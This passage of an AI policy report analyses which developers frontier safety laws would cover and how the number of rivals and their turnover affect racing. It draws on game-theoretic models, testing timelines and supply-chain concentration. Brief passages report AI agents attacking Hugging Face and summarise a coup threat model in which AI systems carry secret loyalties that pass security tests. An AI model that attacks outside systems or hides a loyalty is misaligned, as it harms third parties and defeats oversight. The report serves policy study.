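One sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered developer might have to report regularly on new capabilities in any of its systems. Between those reports, it might also have to report any major decision likely to add more capabilities. Officials would not have to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one.

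They also argue that the companies at the frontier change much more slowly than the models. Since GPT-4, many models but only three companies have held first place, which supports their argument, though the rest of the leading group has changed more.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two main objections. The first is that a company could split its research among several legal entities to keep each one below $1 billion. They reply that banking, labor and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such splitting would be obvious in an industry with so few firms. The second, more serious objection is that a rule for big spenders will miss many of the developers that matter if models well behind the frontier become able to cause mass harm. They think such a rule would still be necessary, but admit they have no very good answer for the developers it doesn't cover.

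The $1 billion trigger is one-twentieth of the annual cost of staying at the frontier, which is about $20 billion at the middle guess used earlier in this report. The law would therefore start to apply long before most newcomers became dangerous. Reflection AI's computing lease alone exceeds the trigger, at $1.8 billion a year, although its first model was far from the top five. Early coverage gives a regulator time to get to know a company, but it also means supervising some that never reach the frontier.

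Ball has since joined OpenAI, which any such rule would cover. He and Ramakrishnan also accept hybrid approaches, in which one large training run subjects a developer to rules about its whole business. SB 53 already works roughly this way.

### Two newcomers that the rules could miss

One hypothetical developer is rich but has hardly sold anything. Another trains a fairly small model on a stronger model's answers and gets close to the frontier at little expense.

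| | Rich newcomer | Distiller |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 3 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Computing cost of that run | $420 million | $7 million |
| Research spending per year | $1.5 billion | $150 million |
| Revenue last year | $20 million | $50 million |
| EU AI Act | Covered once it offers the model in the EU | Covered only if the Commission designates the model |
| California, and New York from 2027 | Must report on releases and incidents, but needs no safety framework | Not covered |
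| $1 billion spending rule | Covered | Not covered |
| Capability test | Covered if someone tests the model | Covered if someone tests the model |

California's revenue test misses well-funded newcomers because money from investors isn't revenue. If Safe Superintelligence, which has raised billions, trained a frontier model before selling anything, it would not need a framework, while a retailer with $1 billion in sales that trained the same model would. The test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a developer that starts selling in January and earns $2 billion by December stays exempt for that whole year. Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule avoids this delay because it also counts planned spending.

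The distiller is harder to cover. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million, so the distiller's $7 million model would have qualified. But the bill's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models, which would have excluded the distiller. The later amendments replaced these tests with California's.

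Regulators could instead count the computation used to train the stronger model toward the distilled model's total. The distiller would then exceed both the EU's and California's thresholds, but so would a hobbyist who trains a tiny model on a chatbot's answers.

The better solution is to cover developers that meet any one of several criteria. California requires a framework only from developers that exceed both its compute and revenue thresholds, so a developer below either one is exempt. A law would cover both newcomers if it applied to any developer that spends $1 billion a year or whose model exceeds a set level on an independent test of dangerous abilities. Testers need the developer's cooperation only if the model is neither on sale nor free to download, and a company with such a model near the frontier will usually be spending enough to be covered anyway.

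### Each rule in the four market outcomes

The table applies five rules to the four outcomes forecast earlier. The most likely outcome is "a stable few" in 2028 and "a changing few" in 2031. The revision times are rough judgments based on the growth rates above.

| Rule | One dominant developer | A stable few | A changing few | Many | Needs revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10²⁶ | Catches the leader and many followers far behind it | Catches nearly all of the group, plus a growing number of weaker firms | Catches rich newcomers, misses distillers | Catches many ordinary models, misses efficient ones | Within two years |
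| Revenue above $500 million | Catches the leader if it sells its models or has other income | Catches the established firms | Misses newcomers for a year or more | Misses most small developers | About every five years |
| Research spending above $1 billion, with duties on the whole company | Catches the leader and its largest rivals | Catches the leading firms and some that are far behind | Catches rich newcomers early, misses distillers | Misses most small developers | Every three years or so |
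| Tested capability | Catches the leader if testers have access to unreleased models | Catches the whole group | Catches both kinds of newcomer after testing | Catches every dangerous model that testers can find | New tests every year |
| Duties on chip and cloud suppliers | Finds the leader's training runs | Finds the group's large runs | Finds rich newcomers before they have a model, misses distillers | Finds only the largest developers | When chips improve sharply or new suppliers appear |

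A rule based on revenue looks most durable if the same few firms stay in front, but lawmakers would then have the least need for a general rule, since they could almost list the companies by name. If the leading firms keep changing, a rule based on spending works better because newcomers spend heavily before they earn much. If there are many capable developers, only testing can find most of the dangerous models, and it would take a great deal of work.

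All five rules also have to reach developers abroad. Three of the eight members of the leading group in August 2026 were Chinese, and neither California nor the EU can easily force a Chinese company to change a model that people have already downloaded.

### Whether the rules protect the firms they cover

Rules that cost every company the same amount are easier for large companies to bear. Europe's privacy law offers some evidence. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers in the week after enforcement began, while concentration among those suppliers rose by 17 percent. The comparison with frontier AI is limited, however, because privacy rules affect thousands of small suppliers, and no frontier developer is small in that sense.

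This is the background to the dispute over Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects a general pause but outlines legislation with five elements:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and the government could block a release, internal use or training.
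- Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators roughly the access its employees have.
- A much stronger model could not help build its successors until a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, had passed.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Stanton reports that Anthropic has already adopted a waiting period of its own, but it lasts only 14 days.

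David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning the largest companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. As VandeHei and Allen report, he argues that big developers with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs, while the many businesses building small custom models can't. Amodei argues against leaving safety to the companies because one company that defects could endanger the public even if all the others behave well. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic. But on the day the essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become, with developers proving their safeguards before each new step.

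No one seems to have published measurements of what frontier safety laws cost the companies they cover. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. That is about 0.015 percent of Anthropic's $65 billion in annual revenue, 2 percent for a firm at California's $500 million revenue threshold, and half the revenue of the rich newcomer in the example. But the newcomer spends $1.5 billion a year on research, so the rules would add less than 1 percent to its budget. A company with a $5 million budget that adapts small models for hospitals could not survive the same cost. Sacks's argument is therefore weak for frontier developers but strong for any small firms the law covers.

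Which developers a safety law covers depends on how it defines a frontier model. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October set the threshold at models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks said the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" but that some of its ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies. He was right that the threshold was too low, since a training run of that size costs $14 million. But "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, because most startups build on other companies' models rather than train large ones from scratch.

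Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Both criticisms can be right, because a law that covers many firms but rarely lets the government block a model would impose costs on small developers without restraining the leaders much. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety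 backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Amodei's five proposals would also affect competition in different ways. Mandatory testing could hurt newcomers most, because a company with one product earns nothing while it waits for approval. The waiting period should mainly slow the developer with the strongest model, since that developer gains most from using its model in research. The effect of limiting the whole industry's pace is the hardest to judge because it depends on the kind of limit. A common ceiling on capability would let followers catch up, but an equal limit on how fast each developer may improve would preserve the current ranking.

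Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability needs no threshold for coverage and applies to a company that distills other developers' models as much as to Google. But it works mainly after harm has occurred, and the threat of a $1 billion judgment means little to a company with $100 million, so liability would put the most pressure on the richest developers and the least on new ones that cut corners.

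### Whether chips are a steadier target

Regulators could also start with the suppliers that every large developer needs. Akimitsu measured concentration along the supply chain and found that it rises steeply from AI models to chipmaking equipment.

| Layer | Largest supplier or suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models on OpenRouter | Largest provider, 19% | 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | Top three, 63% | 1,410 |
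| Chip design software | Top three, 74% | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest firm, about 57% | 4,174 |
| AI chips | One firm, about 86% | At least 7,400 |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |

The figure for AI chips is the square of the leading firm's share alone, so including any competitors would raise it slightly. These figures are for a single point in time and don't show how long each supplier will keep its position. Still, a company trying to replace ASML would have to learn to build some of the most complicated machines in the world, while new AI developers keep joining the leading group.

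Suppliers can help regulators find developers that nobody has heard of. At the chip speed assumed above, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. If cloud companies had to report any customer that rented that many, a regulator would learn about the rich newcomer before it had a model to release. Chip makers could report equally large sales to companies that build their own data centers. Regulators would learn little from these reports about what an established developer was doing. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million such chips at the end of 2025, so a run of this size would use less than 2 percent of them.

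The most concentrated suppliers are also the hardest for American regulators to reach. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. Akimitsu argues that antitrust law can't fix bottlenecks in other countries and that governments have to rely on export controls and industrial policy. Amodei also wants strict limits on China's access to chips and American data centers. Such restrictions can deny a developer computing power, but they can't make it test its models or report accidents.

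Cloud companies are less concentrated than chip makers, but the largest are American and can see which customers are renting large amounts of computing power. That probably matters more for a reporting rule than their lower concentration. A government could use their reports to identify new frontier developers and then apply a safety law to the developers themselves. The distiller would still go unreported because its run needs only about 1,600 chips for 90 days, and a regulator might first hear of it when someone tests the finished model.

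## How the number and turnover of rivals affect racing

Rivals affect how much care each developer wants to take. Most mathematical models of racing between developers predict more danger when there are more competitors. The size of the lead also matters. So does turnover, because a firm that expects to lose its place soon has less to gain from cooperating.

### A race that a careless team can win

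In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

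Suppose a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.7, which gives it a score of 0.2. A weaker team with a capability of 0.6 can beat it by choosing a safety level of 0.3. The chance of disaster then rises from 30 to 70 percent.

The temptation to do this depends on the enmity between teams, e. A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − e if a rival does. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. If nobody knows any team's capability, not even its own, each of n teams chooses

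s = µ / (en)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and beating an equally careful rival instead of losing to it is worth se. The extra danger costs the team ε/n, because its own precautions matter only if it wins, which happens one time in n. Setting the gain, εse/µ, equal to the cost gives the formula. Each added team makes the others' own precautions less likely to matter, so they take fewer.

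The paper gives similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies them with µ = 2, so capability can vary twice as much as safety.

| Teams | Risk if no capability is known, e = 1 | Each team knows its own, e = 1 | All capabilities are public, e = 1 | All capabilities are public, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% | 23% |
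| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% | 45% |
| 8 | 75% | 78% | 78% | 59% |

These percentages depend on arbitrary units, so only comparisons between them are meaningful. With public capabilities, going from eight teams to three lowers the risk by 25 percentage points, and halving the enmity among eight teams lowers it by 19. Better relations between developers could therefore reduce the risk nearly as much as a large cut in their number.

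Adding teams reduces the risk if capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 10 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 0.75 percent with two teams to 0.04 percent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

### How much it matters to be first

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let luck play a part. They study two states, and the leader's chance of winning is

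1 / (1 + exp(−mg))

where g is its lead in score and m is how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and 99 percent if m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety buys a large increase in the chance of winning.

This changes the earlier result from Armstrong and colleagues that knowing more about rivals tends to increase the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in very decisive races, with m above about 6 in their main illustration. Rivals cut corners when they discover that they are close, but relax when they discover that they are far apart. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union had hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By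 1961, the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviets had four.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. Each side then chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner could cause one, provided that both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is at its maximum, and neither side knows its own or its rival's capabilities. This version fits frontier AI better, since the developer in second place also releases powerful models.

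A large lead doesn't always make the follower more cautious. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a lagging state that is only moderately hostile to the leader, or not very capable, holds off using a risky technology until it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier paper by Stafford and others found that a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links unsafe choices to players who are losing ground, though a game with small stakes is weak evidence of how a large company would behave.

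*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same kind of reasoning to AI companies. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much computing power to put into making its models more capable. A faster company is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a disaster at any company destroys them all.

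| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, speed matters half as much for the prize | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three companies, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
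| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the other settings to match them. The model's comparisons are more useful. Halving the importance of speed lowers the risk slightly more than removing one of three companies. With four companies, each already spends as much on capability research as the model allows, so mergers that reduced eight developers to four would not slow any of them down.

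Gan is skeptical of two popular remedies. In Gan's model, a rule making each of the three companies devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, instead of 5, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent, but the companies would regain some speed by raising the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so it would not slow the race in the model. Restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule.

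Whether rivals would respond to that restraint is disputed. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to an article from UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three work, a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly should lead its competitors to slow down as well. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too only if

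prize / value each survivor keeps anyway > N(N − 2)

where N is the number of companies. Otherwise they speed up. The prize has to be more than 3 times the other value with three companies and more than 48 times with eight. Setting a good example may therefore work in a small group and fail in a large one.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that, in a large enough market, firms keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A disaster would hurt them whether or not they took part, so each may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls similar conditions the "suicide region". This could explain why some executives warn about AI while building it as fast as they can, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

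### Spending a lead on safety

A leader can use its advantage to be more careful instead of getting further ahead. Suppose all capabilities are public in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by dropping to about s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, so the leader can safely choose

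s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 pays for a safety level of 0.3 if enmity is at its maximum, and 0.6 if enmity is half that. The average lead is µ/(n + 1), so it shrinks from a quarter of the range of capabilities with three teams to a ninth with eight.

The larger a developer's lead, the longer it can delay a release for testing without being overtaken. GPT-4 led the field for almost a year after its release, so OpenAI could have tested it for months longer without losing first place. When Anthropic took the lead with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its margin on Epoch AI's index was 0.8 points, or about three weeks of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year at the time. Three weeks is enough for the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted before using a much stronger model to build its successors, but a developer that alone waited the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants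 the law to require would probably fall behind.

A rule that applied to everyone would remove that problem. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new model version. They could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. The auditor could allow early use in an emergency, for instance to counter a model that was already doing damage.

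### Why turnover matters as well as number

In the models so far, the race is a single contest. But developers compete repeatedly, so they can punish a rival that cuts corners. The standard model of this is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two developers choose each year whether to be careful or to race. Each gets R if both are careful and P if both race. If only one races, it gets T, the largest payoff, and the careful one gets the smallest.

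In a single year, racing pays better whatever the other does. But suppose each developer is careful until the other races, and then races forever. Let d be patience, the value today of a payoff of 1 next year, and p the yearly chance that a developer loses its place and gets nothing more from the arrangement. Next year's payoff is then worth only δ = d(1 − p) as much as this year's. Staying careful is at least as good as racing if

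R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

d(1 − p) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 10, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 7/9, or 0.78. The table uses d = 0.93 and the turnover rates from earlier sections.

| Turnover rate | Yearly chance of losing one's place | d(1 − p) | Does cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled phase of older markets | 0.5% | 0.93 | Yes |
| Middle estimate for leaving AI's leading group | 7% | 0.86 | Yes |
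| Early phase, main estimate | 13% | 0.81 | Narrowly |
| Early phase, highest estimate | 19% | 0.75 | No |

Cooperation fails once the yearly chance of losing one's place rises above about 16 percent. At 17 percent, d(1 − p) is 0.77, which is too low to sustain cooperation. The early-phase estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, so we can't tell from the older markets whether cooperation would survive in a young market, only that it would be much more fragile there than in a settled one.

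A larger number of rivals and higher turnover also worsen each other's effects. Suppose an agreement collapses when any member leaves the leading group. At the middle exit rate, an agreement between two developers gives 0.80 and just holds, but one among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gives 0.75 and fails. An agreement that survives departures and admits newcomers avoids this problem.

The payoffs are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them. If being careful together were worth 5 instead of 3, the bar would be 0.56 and every row of the table would pass. If it were worth 2, the bar would be 0.89 and only the settled phase would pass. Also, if the careful developer gets 0 when the other races, developers who take turns racing average 5 a year each, more than the 3 they would get from always being careful. Textbook versions usually choose payoffs that rule this out.

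How quickly cheating is detected matters as much as turnover. The calculation assumes that a developer notices within a year that its rival has stopped being careful. If an outside evaluator would notice within three months, the period shortens to match, and even the highest early-phase estimate gives 0.93. If cheating could stay hidden for two years, the main early-phase estimate would give 0.66 and cooperation would fail.

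Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion in a more realistic model. Two firms choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of their top speed. They are in danger whenever the more capable firm is ahead of what safety research can handle. If a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, the outcome depends on the rate of disaster, λ:

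- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace.
- If λ is between that and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Firms therefore race when they think the danger is small and may cooperate when they think it is large. Greater patience helps them cooperate if the danger grows as they get further ahead of safety research. A leader can start cooperation by slowing down until its rival catches up, after which both keep to the safe pace. But if the rival will race regardless, the leader gives up its lead for nothing, and in one example earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had kept racing.

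Firms can also find it harder to cooperate if they use new models internally for a long time before releasing them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone notices. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI* uses a METR chart to estimate that Anthropic's internal models were about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between February and September 2026. If that index resembles Epoch AI's, five points is roughly four months of progress.

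Turnover can also reduce racing, because a lead that won't last is worth less. Gan gives the example of customers who can switch to a later model, so that being first doesn't determine who leads. In the 1990s, a search engine company that foresaw how easily users would leave would have placed little value on a lead. But a developer may believe that whoever first automates AI research will stay ahead for good. It would then expect turnover to end with that advance, and the frequent changes of leader since 2023 would give it no reason to slow down.

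### Evidence from testing times and releases

The most cited evidence that competition has shortened testing is an April 2025 Financial Times report. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, and sources said the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called the change reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, which is based on the same report.

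OpenAI's own documents are consistent with a decline in testing time but less precise. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects testing times from the reports that developers publish with new models. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4, but it didn't state how long they had access. Outside testing of GPT-4o began about two and a half months before its release in May 2024. Many developers disclose no testing times, and evaluators may receive a different version from the one the public gets.

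The complaints continued in July 2026, when some testers told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks to test models. Testing has also become harder for reasons unrelated to rivals, since larger tests need far more computing power, and a modest update may need less testing than GPT-4 did. Still, the small gap between leading models is consistent with competition shortening the tests. On Epoch AI's index, o3 was only about two months ahead of Google's best model, so OpenAI would have lost first place if it had spent six months testing.

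Releases have sped up. Since GPT-4, a model has typically held first place for about seven weeks. Competition is one likely cause, but AI also now does much of the research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents do over three times as much research per day as its human staff.

Developers do sometimes slow down. OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, described tighter security and monitoring. Yet within three weeks the company had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated a critical cybersecurity risk. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at first, at the US government's request, so that officials could assess it, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). These cases suggest that an accident or a government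 can interrupt a race, at least briefly.

This evidence supports the claim that rivalry shortens testing. It can't show how much safer three developers would be than eight, because none of it compares similar developers facing different levels of competition.

### The dangers of having only one developer

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging all Western efforts to build AGI would do more harm than good. Forethought expects a merger to reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can still compete and regulation could restrain several separate companies. Rivals also have reasons to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

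Its main objection is that one project would have too much power. The project would have no competitor to expose its misconduct, and less reason to sell its best systems. It would also probably work so closely with the US government that neither could check the other. The project's founders could limit its power by law, or let other companies adapt and sell its models. But a government can reverse such policies more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

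Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes the worst case, in which a few people use advanced AI to seize a country. Coups have always needed many supporters, such as soldiers who obey orders and officials who keep the state running. AI could remove that obstacle in three ways:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Whoever builds an AI system could give it a secret loyalty that passes security tests.
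- A few people could have sole access to AI that is better than any human expert at strategy, weapons development or hacking.

Having several developers helps most against secret loyalties in AI systems and against one group having sole access to advanced capabilities. Competitors employ people with the skills to find a hidden loyalty, and they sell similar capabilities to others. But a head of state could still buy loyal robots from one of the developers. Turnover also helps, since a developer that loses its lead within months has little time to exploit it.

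How one weighs these dangers depends on whether one fears accidents or abuses of power more. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues focus on accidents, and find that consolidation can help in some conditions and that giving a small number of firms more resources can make them safer. They also see merit in a cautious public project that competes with private developers, which would add a competitor, but one that does not cut corners to win.

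### Does American concentration help while China competes?

Merging the American developers would not end the race, because Chinese developers were only four to six months behind the leader in August 2026. Anthropic was about three weeks ahead of OpenAI that summer and about four months ahead of Moonshot, the closest Chinese developer. A merger would still have given the leader up to four months for extra safety work, instead of three weeks.

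Forethought expects, however, that a single Western project would prompt China to speed up, combine its own efforts and try harder to steal the project's models. The United States might also find it politically harder to pause if it had created the project to beat China. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more broadly that racing makes the other side more likely to race, and that the benefits of winning may be smaller than supporters of racing think. It is responding to supporters who treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country should race whatever the other does.

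The two countries could also bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which a leader shares some of its discoveries with a follower that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power while checking that they don't build weapons. When the rewards of winning are high, the deal works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too large nor too small.

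A common rule would let American developers use the same four months without merging. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had to wait 90 days before using a much stronger model to build its successor, none would lose ground to the others, and all three would probably stay ahead of Moonshot if they started from Anthropic's position. But Google was about five months behind Anthropic in August. The wait would also use up most of the American lead, so lawmakers could not require it for every new model unless the lead grew again or China accepted a similar limit.
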